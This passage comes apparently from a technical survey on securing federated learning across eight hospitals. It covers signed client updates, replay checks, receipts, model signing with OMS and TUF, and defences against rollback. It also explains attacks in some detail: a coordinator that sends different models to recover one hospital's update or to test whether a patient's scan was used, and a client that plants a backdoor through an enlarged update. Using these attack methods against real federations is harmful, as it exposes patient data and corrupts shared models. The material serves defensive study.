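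The sample count and the configuration hash are only the hospital's claims. It may not have 60,000 scans or have followed the configuration, but it cannot later say that somebody else entered the sample count.

The client field doesn't prevent plagiarism, because a client that gets hold of another's update can sign it as its own. *PoCQ* (2026), a design without a central server, has every participant first send a *commitment*, a value that fixes the update without revealing it. Participants disclose their updates only after all the commitments are in, when it is too late to copy one. If a participant reuses its own old commitment, the reuse can be detected without examining the update.

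The job, round, base model and configuration are the same for all eight hospitals, so the coordinator can put them in one signed *round record*, and each client can sign the hash of that record instead of four separate fields. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026), a design for anonymous clients, uses this kind of record. Its record contains the round number, a hash of the model, references to the rules in force and the submission window. Two servers sign it, and a public log accepts only one record per round. A hospital that keeps the record can also show what the coordinator asked it to do, for instance if someone later blames it for training with the wrong learning rate.

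### Turning the message into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, so the client and the coordinator must turn the fields into the same bytes. Joining the fields end to end can make two different messages identical. For example, job "scan1" in round 12 and job "scan11" in round 2 both become "scan112", and a signature on one would be valid for the other. Mishra and colleagues avoid this with an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and marks where each one ends. *iGRAIL* joins its fields end to end, which is safe as long as the client name, round and nonce each have a fixed length. If all eight fields have fixed lengths, each message is under 200 bytes, and the messages for all 1,600 updates total about 0.3 MB.

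The message should begin with a label such as "client update, version 1". Suppose a hospital also uses its update-signing key to log in, by signing a random number from the server. A dishonest server could instead send the bytes of an invented update message, and the hospital's software would sign them. If logins and updates have different labels, a signature made for one is not valid for the other.

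Two programs can save the same 25 million weights as different bytes. One may list the layers in another order, use 64-bit numbers or add the date. If the coordinator loads an update, saves it again and hashes the result, an honest hospital's signature can therefore fail verification. The simplest solution is for the hospital to hash the finished file, and for the coordinator to hash the file exactly as it arrived and keep it for later disputes. The file should also contain the names and shapes of the layers, because if the hospital sends them separately, an attacker can swap two layers of equal size without changing the hash.

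### The order of the checks

The coordinator can check a submission as follows.

```
receive(message, signature, file):
    m = read the fixed-length fields of message
    key = registered key of m.client
    if there is no valid key:                      reject "unauthorised"
    if signature does not match key and message:   reject "bad signature"
    if message is in the list of accepted ones:    return the earlier receipt
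    if m.job, m.round, m.base_model or m.config
       differs from the open round:                reject "wrong context"
    if the deadline is over:                       reject "late"
    if m.nonce is not the open nonce of m.client:  reject "replay"
    if file is larger than the limit:              reject "too large"
    if hash(file) differs from m.update_hash:      reject "altered file"
    update = load file as plain numbers
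    if shapes are wrong or values are absurd:      reject "malformed"
    in one database transaction:
        confirm that the nonce is still open, then close it
        store message, signature and file
    return a signed receipt
```

The coordinator runs the checks that take little work first and leaves the dangerous step until late. Every check up to the nonce check needs only the short message and its signature, so the coordinator can reject a sender before accepting any of the 100 MB file.

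Loading a client's update before checking its signature is dangerous. Many programs written with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, save models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions to call functions, which Python carries out while loading the file. If a coordinator loads the weights before hashing them to check the signature, an attacker's code has already run by the time the check fails.

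Checking the signature first limits this risk to files from enrolled clients but doesn't remove it, since an intruder on a hospital's machine can sign a malicious file. The coordinator should therefore also require a format that holds only numbers and their layout, such as safetensors.

The coordinator marks the nonce as used only at the end of its checks. If it did so earlier, an attacker could send hospital 3's genuine message with a garbage file and use up the nonce before the real file arrived. The coordinator must mark the nonce and store the update in a single transaction, or two copies that arrive at the same moment could both be accepted.

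Clients often have a harmless reason to send the same update twice. A hospital whose connection breaks can't tell whether its update arrived, so it sends the update again, and the coordinator returns the earlier receipt. Mishra and colleagues also distinguish repeated updates from conflicting ones. Their servers ignore an identical resubmission, but if a client sends two different updates in one round, they exclude both and record a fault.

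### Replaying hospital 3's update

Suppose the operator of a storage service keeps hospital 3's submission from round 40, including the message and signature. In round 41 the operator holds back the hospital's new submission and delivers the old one instead.

The coordinator finds a registered key and a valid signature, because hospital 3 did sign the message. The message is also on the coordinator's list of accepted messages, so the coordinator returns the receipt from round 40 and adds nothing to the new average. If the operator intercepted the message in round 40 before the coordinator could accept it, it won't be on the list. The coordinator still rejects it without opening the file, because its round number is 40 instead of 41 and its model hash is from round 39 instead of round 40. If the operator changes the round number to 41, the signature no longer matches. Hospital 3's new update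 is still missing, but the coordinator knows this and can phone the hospital.

A coordinator that checked only a signature on the update's hash, and kept no list, would have accepted the old update. If clients send differences, the coordinator would apply hospital 3's step from round 40 again and miss what the hospital learned in round 41. If they send full weights and hospital 3 has a quarter of the scans, a quarter of the new average would be one round out of date. One such replay does little harm, but the operator could repeat it in all 160 remaining rounds. Hospital 3 would then contribute nothing new, while the coordinator's records would list it as taking part every time.

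Context binding does not stop hospital 3 from reusing its own work. To avoid training again, it could put its weights from round 40 into a new message for round 41 and sign that. The coordinator can catch an exact copy by comparing the hash of the weights with all earlier hashes, which take up only 51 kB for 1,600 updates.

A replayed update is harder to detect if the client has altered it slightly. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) detects replays by comparing hashes of the models' predictions, but acknowledges that a client can evade this by changing its old weights a little. It therefore also requires proofs that each update moves the weights by a meaningful amount and changes the model's internal representations. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) instead tries to remove the motive for replays by paying clients only for the part of an update that points in a new direction compared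 with recent updates. However, the list of recent directions has a fixed length, so a client might be able to earn money from an old update again once its direction has dropped off the list.

### iGRAIL's admission rule

*iGRAIL* condenses its checks into one formula:

$$v_k = a_k \, I_k \, S_k \, F_k$$

Each factor is 1 if client $k$'s update passes a check and 0 if it fails:

- $a_k$ (authorisation): the client has permission to take part.
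- $I_k$ (integrity): the hash of the encrypted update, client, round and nonce matches the recorded hash.
- $S_k$ (signature): the client's signature is valid.
- $F_k$ (freshness): the round is the current one and the nonce is unused.

A single failure makes the product 0 and excludes the update.

The client does not sign the job, base model, configuration or sample count, even though the system weights each update by its sample count. If one service ran two jobs with the same clients, an update could pass all four checks in the wrong job. The client also signs the encrypted form of its update. Anyone can check that signature, but an auditor needs the decryption key to find out which weights the hospital sent.

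The evaluation of the rule is limited to one decision for each of four cases. The system accepted a valid update and rejected a tampered one, a replayed one and an unauthorised one. These results confirm that the program implements the formula.

In another experiment, one of three clients turned malicious in round 6 of 20. Accuracy dropped sharply with ordinary federated learning and stayed roughly level with iGRAIL, but the two systems faced different attacks. The ordinary system averaged in a poisoned update, while iGRAIL received a submission that no longer matched its signature, which any signature check would reject. iGRAIL would also have averaged in the poisoned update if the malicious client had signed it properly, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

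Protecting a 4 MB update took 2.4 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took 2.5. If the time grows in proportion to size, each step would take about 60 milliseconds for a 100 MB update. In a 20-round run on 100,000 patient records, verification took 0.045 of the 37 seconds.

### When an old base model is legitimate

iGRAIL's freshness check accepts only the current round. This suits eight hospitals that wait for one another, but some federations train *asynchronously*: the coordinator applies each update as soon as it arrives, and a slow hospital may return an update to a model that is already several versions old. If the coordinator rejected all such updates, it would shut out the hospitals with the slowest computers, along with their patients' data.

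The coordinator can set a *staleness limit* instead. If the current model is version $v$ and the update started from version $b$, the update's staleness is $s = v - b$, and the coordinator accepts it if $s \le s_{\max}$. The coordinator may also give stale updates less weight, for instance by dividing their weight by $\sqrt{1+s}$, so that an update three versions old gets half the weight of one based on the current version.

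A staleness limit keeps out updates that are too old to help the model, but it does not stop replays. Suppose the limit is five versions. Hospital 3 downloads version 148 and returns its update when the current version is 150. An attacker then resends the same submission at versions 151, 152 and 153. Every copy is within the limit, so without another check the coordinator would apply the update four times.

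To prevent this, the coordinator can send a one-time ticket with each model, and the client signs the ticket number instead of the round number. The coordinator accepts an update only if the ticket is unused, the base model is the one sent with the ticket, and $v - b \le s_{\max}$. Hospital 3's first submission uses up its ticket, so the coordinator rejects the copies whatever their age. The staleness limit also lets the coordinator delete a model's tickets once the model is more than $s_{\max}$ versions old, because the age check would reject any update that used them.

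An attacker can also reduce a genuine update's weight by delaying it until it barely meets the limit. Signatures don't prevent this, but the coordinator can see how long each ticket has been outstanding and ask the hospital what happened.

### Signing an update that the coordinator cannot read

With secure aggregation, the coordinator never receives the plain update, so the client has to sign something else. In Rizzini and colleagues' model of a training record, the client can sign an encrypted update or a commitment.

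The simplest option is to sign the masked value, such as the 14 that a hospital sent in the earlier example to hide its update of 5. The hospital can sign the 14 together with the usual fields. The coordinator can then check who sent it, which round it is for, and whether anyone changed it.

Clients need new masks in every round. If a hospital used the same mask twice, the coordinator could subtract one masked value from the other and learn how the hospital's update had changed. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), clients split their updates into secret shares derived from inputs specific to the round, so comparing rounds reveals nothing more.

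Because the masks are new each round, a replayed update also corrupts the total. Suppose the two updates in round 41 are again 5 and 3 but the mask is 4. The first hospital adds the mask and sends 9, and the second subtracts it and sends −1. If an attacker replaces the 9 with the old 14, the total is 13 instead of 8. In a real system the masks are large random numbers, so one replay makes the whole round's total useless. The signed round number lets the coordinator discard the 14 before adding it.

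The coordinator cannot read a masked update, however, so it can't check for absurdly large weights, compare the update with those of other hospitals or recognise a copy of an old one. The signed sample count is also less reliable, because the hospital multiplies its update by the count before masking it, and nobody can see whether it used the 20,000 that it signed or 60,000.

Commitments allow some checks without revealing the update. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have clients commit to each weight $m$ with

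$$C = mG + oH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a group, such as points on an elliptic curve, and $o$ is a random number that hides $m$. If you add up several commitments, you get a commitment to the sum of the weights, so anyone can check a total against the signed commitments. The clients sign the session and round as well, so that nobody can mix inputs from different rounds. At a typical 32 bytes each, commitments to 25 million weights would take up 800 MB, eight times as much as the update. In this design the coordinator still sees the plain updates, and the commitments hide them only from everyone else.

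A client can also prove facts about an update without revealing it. In ACORN, one of the systems Rizzini and colleagues review, each masked update comes with zero-knowledge proofs that the client masked it correctly, that its values lie in an allowed range and that it meets further conditions, such as a limit on its overall size.

Mishra and colleagues split each update $x$ between two servers that they assume do not collude. Each server receives a share that looks random, and together they check only that $\sum x_i^2$ stays below a limit. A harmful update below the limit still passes. The client's proof covers the hashes of both shares, so nobody can combine a share from one submission with a share from another. The client mixes a random number into each hash so that an outsider cannot guess a share and test the guess against the hash. If the servers reject an update, outsiders have to trust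 the decision because nobody else can repeat the check.

This design also hides who sent the update, so it may suit phones. The client computes a pseudonym $N = \hat{g}^{\,u}$ from its secret $u$ and a value $\hat{g}$ derived from the round record. The pseudonym stays the same within a round, which reveals a second update from the same client, but it changes in the next round, and nobody can link the old pseudonym to the new one. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) achieves the same with group signatures, which show only that some member of a group signed. Mishra and colleagues measured about 2.1 milliseconds to create a submission and 3.0 to verify it. Like Ed25519, though, their method relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break.

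### Receipts

These checks protect the coordinator from bad submissions, but they don't help a hospital whose valid update the coordinator ignores. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for proving that clients and servers follow agreed rules, explicitly excludes this case. Its server proves that it correctly combined the updates it recorded, but not that it recorded every update it received.

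A signed receipt lets a client prove that the coordinator omitted its update. When the coordinator accepts a submission, it signs the hash of the client's message and the time of arrival. After the round, it publishes the hashes of the updates it included and a reason for each one it left out. If hospital 3 has a receipt from before the deadline and its update appears nowhere on the list, it can prove the omission to anyone, and the coordinator can't claim that the update came too late. In *Setup Once, Secure Always*, clients already check a list of participants every round, so a hospital would notice that it was missing, but without a receipt it couldn't prove that it had sent anything.

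The coordinator can also take the update and refuse to issue a receipt. The hospital then knows at once that something is wrong and can complain before the deadline, but it has no proof.

Involving more parties makes such a refusal harder. In *Fantastyc* (2024), a blockchain-based system with several servers, the servers sign the hash of each client's update, and the resulting proofs go into the blockchain transaction that determines which updates count in the round. Eight hospitals could more simply send their signed messages to one another before the deadline. With both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA-87 signature, each message is about 5 kB, so the 56 messages per round total less than 0.3 MB. The other hospitals could then confirm that hospital 3 had an update ready in time, though not that the coordinator received the file.

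Lesaignoux and colleagues use a public board instead of receipts. Clients post their signed commitments on it, and nobody can delete anything from it. After the deadline, anyone who checks the coordinator's proof also checks that it covers every validly signed commitment on the board. Everyone has to agree on what the board contained at the deadline, and the federation needs a rule for clients that post a commitment but never send the weights.

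If the coordinator publishes which updates it left out, a malicious client learns whether its update got past the filter and can adjust the next one to stay just inside the limit. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore let only the coordinator know which updates were excluded and how many. A hospital can verify that the coordinator applied the agreed rule to its update, but it never learns whether the update was included.

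## Publishing the global model so that every client receives the same one

At the end of a round, the coordinator sends every hospital the new global model. Good tools for signing it already exist. It is harder for a hospital to check that the other seven received the same model, because most federations give clients no way to contact each other except through the coordinator.

### Signing a model of many files

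A release usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the training program, its settings and a short description. If the coordinator signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from round 40 with the settings from round 12, and every signature would still be valid.

The coordinator can prevent this by hashing each file, listing the names and hashes in a *manifest*, and signing the manifest:

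```
weights.safetensors    9f2c 71d0 ...
train.py               41ab 08e6 ...
settings.json          d07e 5c39 ...
release.json           5b13 aa42 ...
```

A hospital checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it received and compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest. The check fails if any file has been changed, removed or added.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signed manifests partly for speed. A computer can hash several files in parallel, and someone who needs only some files can check just those. For extremely large models, the signer can also split a file and hash the pieces separately, though a 100 MB model doesn't need this.

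The guidance also suggests a *root hash*, one short value for the whole release. To compute it, the signer puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and hashes the result. Hospitals can use this value as the base model hash that they sign with their updates, which then also covers the training program and settings.

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as possible after making it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. For the same reason, a hospital should check the files just before loading them into memory, even if it checked them after the download.

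### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a common format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signature is a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to change or repackage the model, and the format works with any type of model.

OMS lets the signer use a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate or a certificate from an organisation's own CA. The signer can also use Sigstore, a service for signing without a long-lived key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a public log, where an organisation can look for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

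A hospital federation doesn't need Sigstore, because the hospitals already know the coordinator's certificate. The coordinator can keep the private key in a hardware device, so an intruder on its server can't copy the key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS software, lists only elliptic-curve keys for such devices. A federation that also wants an ML-DSA signature would have to add it separately.

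NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a user finds the model's version tag in a download address, downloads the model and signature under that tag along with NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a command that checks them together. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three. Hospitals can avoid this weakness by using the certificate they checked at enrolment. IBM instead signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity, and its *signature verification* gives the email address users should expect.

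These releases are finished models, whereas a federation publishes a new one every round. CoSAI leaves signing in federated learning to future research.

### Why an old model still passes the check

An OMS signature covers the files' names and hashes, but the format has no standard field for a version number or an expiry date. Maruseac and colleagues list the model version among the details they hope to add. The signed content follows a general format called in-toto, whose *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the format's own type, the files concerned, the type of any further content, and that content. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions that the last field could hold a version number, but the OMS software's documentation describes such additions as a future plan.

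The signature on the model from round 12 is therefore still valid in round 150. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't change this, because users can verify a signature long after the certificate has expired. NVIDIA's procedure has the same gap, since the user takes the version tag from the download address, not the signed content. If the catalogue delivered an older model with that model's signature, the check should still succeed.

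As CoSAI writes, signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but the distributor can still hand out an old release with a known flaw.

A federation can work around the missing field by writing the job and round into a separate file, such as *release.json* in the example. The manifest covers this file like any other, so nobody can change the round number without invalidating the signature. The hospital's software must read the file and compare the round with the one it expects. It should also confirm that the manifest lists the file, because OMS software such as Sigstore's *model_signing* lets a signer leave files out.

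### Two models with valid signatures

A dishonest coordinator can prepare two releases for round 40 and sign both manifests. It sends one to hospital 3 and the other to the remaining seven. Every hospital finds a valid signature, the right job and the right round.

If hospital 3 later compares its release with another hospital's and the models differ, the two signatures prove that the coordinator equivocated, because an honest coordinator signs only one model per round. This proof works only if the signed files include the round number. Otherwise, as with a plain OMS signature, the coordinator could claim that the models came from different rounds.

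A coordinator might equivocate to give one hospital a worse model than the others, for instance after a dispute over payment. It can also equivocate to learn about a hospital's data, even if secure aggregation hides the updates.

### The model-inconsistency attack

In the *gradient suppression* attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the coordinator sends seven of the eight hospitals a model that makes their updates zero, so the sum is the eighth hospital's update. The coordinator can make such a model without knowing anything about the hospitals' data. Many image models pass the result of each layer through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

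$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; x\theta + b)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $\theta$ and $b$ are weights. If the coordinator sets $\theta$ to 0 and $b$ to −1, the output is 0 for every scan. A small change to either weight leaves the output at 0, so the model's error stays the same and training does not change the weights. In many modern networks, the coordinator only needs to zero the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers. A variant of the attack works for networks without ReLU.

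The attack also works if the hospitals send full weights. The seven hospitals return the altered model $\tilde{w}$ exactly as they received it. If the hospitals count equally, the total is

$$v = 7\tilde{w} + w_3,$$

and the coordinator, which made $\tilde{w}$, can subtract it seven times to get hospital 3's weights $w_3$. Each attack takes one round. The coordinator could therefore spy on all eight hospitals in 8 of the 200 rounds and train honestly in the rest.

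Pasquini and colleagues assumed a perfect secure-aggregation protocol, a trustworthy list of public keys and no cooperation between the server and any client. They applied an existing reconstruction method to the updates they recovered and showed example reconstructions for two image datasets.

The seven other hospitals could notice this attack, because an all-zero update is very unlikely in normal training. If they refused to take part in the aggregation, the coordinator would have too few participants to remove the masks. But the coordinator can make the attack harder to notice by sending them a well-trained model and hospital 3 an untrained one. A well-trained model needs only small corrections, so hospital 3's much larger update would dominate the total.

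The *canary-gradient* attack is even harder to notice. Suppose the coordinator has a scan of a particular patient and wants to know whether hospital 3 trained on it. It prepares hospital 3's model so that two weights change only if the scan is in the training data. In the other hospitals' copies, it disables the same two weights so that they never change. If the total shows a change in those two positions, the change must have come from hospital 3.

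Pasquini and colleagues tested this on a small image network in which two weights make up less than 0.001% of the total. They combined three standard collections of small images in six ways and tried 50 target images in each setting. The attack detected every target that was in the batch but sometimes gave a false alarm, such as when the batch contained a similar picture. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images, and above 96% in the worst setting. When clients trained for several steps before reporting, accuracy was around 97%. Medical scans of the same body part look much alike, so false alarms might be more common in a hospital federation.

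Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation gives clients no additional security against a malicious server. The protocols' security proofs assume that the server has no influence over the clients' inputs, but in federated learning it does, because each update depends on the model that the server sent.

This conclusion applies to a coordinator that manipulates models. Secure aggregation still protects the updates from someone who can only read what an honest coordinator receives, such as a thief with a copy of its database. The attack also requires clients to accept different models without noticing. If all eight hospitals check that their models match, the coordinator can still send everyone the same manipulated model, but a canary would then reveal only that one of the eight had the scan, not which one.

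Hospitals could instead add random noise to their updates before sending them. Enough noise prevents the coordinator from reconstructing images, but it makes the global model less accurate. It also doesn't hide which hospital the remaining information came from.

### Making sure that the models match

The table compares five ways to prevent or detect equivocation about models.

| Method | Additional cost per round | What it depends on | Does it produce evidence against the coordinator? |
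|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing the model's hash into the masks | One hash per client, no messages | Secure aggregation and a registered key for each client | No |
| Authentication codes sent to intermediate servers | One code per client, plus running the servers | At least one honest intermediate server and two honest clients | No |
| Comparing signed hashes among clients | One message between every pair, in each direction | Registered keys, and clients that stay online | Yes |
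| Publishing the hash in a shared log | One entry, and one lookup per client | A log that shows everyone the same entries | Yes |
| Requiring several members to sign each release | Several signatures and a short wait | A limit on the number of dishonest signers | Yes |

Mixing the hash into the masks changes only how clients generate them. Two hospitals normally derive their mask from a shared secret. Pasquini and colleagues propose deriving it from both the secret and the received model. In the earlier example, the hospitals wanted to send 5 and 3, and both used the mask 9. If the coordinator sent them different models, the first might still derive 9 but the second 2. They would then send 5 + 9 = 14 and 3 − 2 = 1, which add up to 15 instead of 8. Real masks are very large random numbers, so the coordinator would learn nothing from such a total.

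Mixing in the hash suits phones because they don't have to exchange any additional messages. That matters in a large fleet. *Flamingo*, a secure-aggregation protocol for such fleets, is designed for jobs with 100,000 to 10 million clients, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a round. However, clients aren't alerted to an attempted attack. Only the coordinator receives the useless total, and its operator can blame a technical fault. One client that hashes the wrong file by mistake also spoils the total for everyone.

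*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) places a layer of intermediate servers between the clients and the coordinator. Each client computes a message authentication code from the model it received and sends the code to these servers to reveal any differences between the clients' models. Clients set up their keys once for the whole training and can join in any round, which Sultan and colleagues say *Flamingo* does not allow. Aggregation still works if all but two clients drop out. The federation has to find organisations to run the servers, and the paper suggests cloud providers. Because more than one party can compute an authentication code, a mismatch would warn the clients but wouldn't prove to an outsider that the coordinator had cheated.

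Eight hospitals can simply tell one another which model they received. Each signs the root hash together with the job and round, and sends the signed message to the other seven, which takes 56 short messages per round. The messages can go through the coordinator, because it can't change them without invalidating the signatures. The round number is essential here too, because without it the coordinator could send hospital 3 the model from round 20 again and forward the other hospitals' old messages as confirmation.

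The hospitals have to finish this comparison before they send their updates, because afterwards the coordinator would already have what it wanted. They also need a rule for missing messages. If hospital 3 waits for all seven, one broken connection stops the training, but if it carries on without some of them, the coordinator can hold back the ones that don't match.

With 5,000 phones, the same exchange would take about 25 million messages, and every phone would have to stay online for another step. Pasquini and colleagues note that some secure-aggregation protocols could include this step in their set-up phase, but not in rounds that reuse an earlier set-up.

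With a shared log, clients don't need to contact each other. The coordinator publishes one root hash per round, and each client looks it up before training. Sigstore's log alone isn't enough. The OMS software checks that a model has an entry in the log, but if a coordinator signs two models for round 40, both have entries, and each hospital would find the entry for the model it received. Either the log must reject a second entry for the same round, as in Mishra and colleagues' design, or somebody has to search for duplicates. The OMS software also works with a private log, but if the coordinator runs that log, the hospitals need proof that they all see the same entries.

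The federation can also take away the coordinator's power to release a model alone. Hospitals then accept a release only if at least $q$ of the $n$ members have signed its root hash, and each member signs only one root hash per round. To release two models in the same round, the coordinator would need two groups of $q$ signers. Any two such groups have at least $2q - n$ members in common, and all of those would have to break the rule by signing twice. If at most $f$ members are dishonest, the coordinator cannot release two models as long as

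$$2q - n > f.$$

If five of the eight hospitals must sign, any two groups of signers share at least two hospitals, so one dishonest hospital cannot get two different models signed for the same round. If six must sign, the groups share at least four, and even three dishonest hospitals cannot do it, but training stops whenever three hospitals are offline. The same calculation applies when hospitals compare hashes directly and some messages are missing. If at most one hospital is dishonest, hospital 3 can continue once it has five matching hashes, including its own.

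An OMS signature is a separate file, so each hospital can add its own without changing the model. If five hospitals each sign with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-87, their signatures add about 23 kB to a release. Software can sign automatically during the 200 rounds, although the federation may want a person at each hospital to approve the final model before doctors use it. According to its *Security model*, Sigstore also divides responsibility for the root of trust, on which its certificates depend, among five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions.

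These signatures show only that the members agreed on one release for the round. If the hospitals also want assurance that the model is good, they have to test it on their own scans before signing.

### Models that differ on purpose

Some federations deliberately give clients different models. A children's hospital, for example, may need a model that differs from the one for adults.

Personalization causes little difficulty for comparing models if each model has a common part and a personal part. The hospitals train the common layers together, and each hospital keeps its own final layers, which it never sends to the coordinator. If the common layers are in a separate file, the hospitals can compare the hash of that file alone. A hospital can also adapt the finished common model to its own patients without affecting the comparison.

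Other coordinators sort similar clients into groups and train one model for each group. Hospitals can then compare hashes within their group, and the coordinator has to aggregate each group's updates separately. But a dishonest coordinator could put hospital 3 in a group of its own, and the group's total would then be hospital 3's update. The federation can prevent this by publishing the list of groups and setting a minimum group size, though eight hospitals can hardly form more than two groups.

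Comparing hashes doesn't work if the coordinator computes a different model for every client, because a hospital can't tell from a hash whether its model is personalised or manipulated. Publishing the hash of each client's model would prevent the coordinator from later denying what it sent, but wouldn't stop the attack. The hospitals would have to check how the coordinator produced the models, for instance by having it compute them in a TEE, or accept that the coordinator may be able to see their updates.

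Asynchronous training raises a similar problem, because the coordinator combines updates that started from different versions of the model. Masks that depend on the model would no longer cancel, and Pasquini and colleagues describe efficient protection in this setting as an open problem. A log of all versions would let each hospital check that its model is genuine, but the coordinator would still choose which version each hospital gets. It could send seven hospitals the nearly finished version 190 and send hospital 3 version 1, so that hospital 3's large update dominates the total. Both versions would have valid signatures and log entries, so hospital 3 could protect itself only by recognising that version 1 is too old.

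## Making clients refuse old versions of the model

A signature on a model stays valid after newer versions are released. To detect that version 1 is too old, hospital 3 therefore has to store the number of the newest version it has accepted and compare every later offer with it. This check doesn't help if an attacker withholds new versions, and it fails if the hospital loses the stored number. Developers of software updaters have worked on these problems since 2009, and a federation can adopt most of their rules.

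### Why an old model is worth serving

An old model is useful to an attacker if a later version fixed a fault in it. The fault may be a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. A malicious client can insert a complete backdoor into a single version by enlarging its update to offset the averaging. As *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) shows, the honest clients' changes are close to zero late in training, so the enlarged update makes the new global model almost identical to the attacker's.

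The server may notice and repair the damage. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) includes a recovery mechanism that restores the global model without making honest clients start again. But the poisoned version still has a valid signature, so a storage operator who kept a copy can serve it to clients months later.

Other old versions have known weaknesses, such as misreading images from a new type of scanner. A federation may also have retrained its model because a patient withdrew consent. A clinic that goes back to the earlier version is again using a model trained on that patient's scans.

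Radicle, a peer-to-peer system for sharing code, was vulnerable to this kind of attack until version 1.7.0. Its users sign a file that lists the current state of their work. According to Radicle's *disclosure of vulnerability in signed references* (2026), an attacker could replay any earlier file with its signature.

### Rollback, freeze, mix-and-match and fast-forward

The Update Framework's *Security* page describes four attacks that exploit old files or version numbers. For a client that holds version 41, they would look like this:

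- *Rollback*: the attacker serves version 37.
- *Freeze*: the attacker keeps serving version 41 after version 42 has come out, so the client doesn't learn that there is a newer one.
- *Mix-and-match*: the attacker combines files that were never current together, such as the model from round 41 and the program that prepared scans in round 12.
- *Fast-forward*: the attacker signs a version number far above the real one. The client then mistakes every genuine release for a rollback.

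Comparing version numbers stops a rollback but doesn't detect a freeze, because the client never sees an older number. In a fast-forward attack, the client has accepted an inflated version number, so the comparison makes it reject genuine models.

### Four roles for signing

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF adds small signed files, called metadata, that describe the large files a client downloads. It divides the signing among four roles, so someone who steals one key can do only limited harm. The table shows how eight hospitals could assign these roles.

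| Role | What its file contains | Who signs in the federation | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each needs | Five of the eight hospitals, with keys kept offline | Once a year, or when a key changes |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file in a release | Five of the eight hospitals | Every round |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | The coordinator | Every round |
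| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot | The coordinator's server, automatically | Every few hours |

The snapshot matters if different people sign different parts of a release, for instance if an engineering team signs the program that prepares the scans and the hospitals sign the model. No single manifest then covers all the files, but the snapshot shows which versions belong together.

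A federation can't fully follow the TUF specification, which recommends keeping every key offline except the timestamp key (and that of an optional role for download mirrors), because fetching a key from a safe every six hours is impractical. The hospitals can instead use *delegation*, in which one role lets other keys sign for certain files. The main targets keys stay offline, and staff use them only to approve models for use on patients. They delegate the folder with the training rounds to eight keys on the hospitals' servers, five of which must sign. An attacker would then have to break into five institutions to publish a false training model, and the stolen keys still couldn't be used to approve a model for patients.

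The targets file should list only the current model, always under the same name. If it also listed an old model, such as "model-37", and the client learned from an unsigned message which file to fetch, an attacker could make the client fetch the old model without breaking any of TUF's rules.

Large software collections can require a lot of metadata. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos calculated that existing rollback protection would make each user download metadata totalling two to three times the size of an average package every month. Eight hospitals sharing one model don't have this problem. TUF writes signatures as text, which doubles their length, so seven pairs of Ed25519 and ML-DSA-87 signatures bring a round's metadata to about 70 kB. That is less than 0.1% of a 100 MB model, although it would add about 80% to the download of the 87 kB digit model mentioned earlier.

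### The client's checks in order

The Update Framework gives a fixed order for the checks. If one fails, the client stops, keeps its current model and reports the reason.

1. The client notes the time and uses it for every expiry check in this run, so that a file can't expire halfway through.
2. It looks for a newer root file. If it has root 3, it accepts only a file numbered exactly 4, with enough signatures from both the keys in root 3 and the keys in root 4. It repeats this until there are no more root files and then checks that the last one hasn't expired. If the timestamp or snapshot key has changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which undoes a fast-forward attack.
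3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. A version number lower than the stored one means a rollback. An equal number means there is nothing new, and the client stops without an error. If the number is higher, the client also checks that the snapshot number in the file hasn't gone down and that the file hasn't expired, which limits a freeze. Only then does it store the file.
4. It downloads the snapshot, whose version number and hash must match the timestamp file. This prevents mix-and-match attacks. After checking the signature, the client makes sure that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower number, and that the snapshot hasn't expired.
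5. It checks the targets file's signature and expiry date, and compares its version number with the one in the snapshot.
6. It downloads the model, stops if the file is longer than the listed size, and compares the hash.

### A client that holds version 41

Suppose a hospital's client accepts version 41 on Monday at noon. For simplicity, the timestamp, snapshot and model are all numbered 41. The timestamp file is valid for 18 hours, and a new version comes out every six hours.

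Suppose a client has accepted version 41 and a storage operator then serves it the complete set of files from version 37. The signatures are valid, but the client reports a rollback because 37 is lower than 41. An attacker who had stolen the timestamp key could sign a new timestamp file, number 42, that points to snapshot 37. The client would reject that too, because the snapshot number has gone down.

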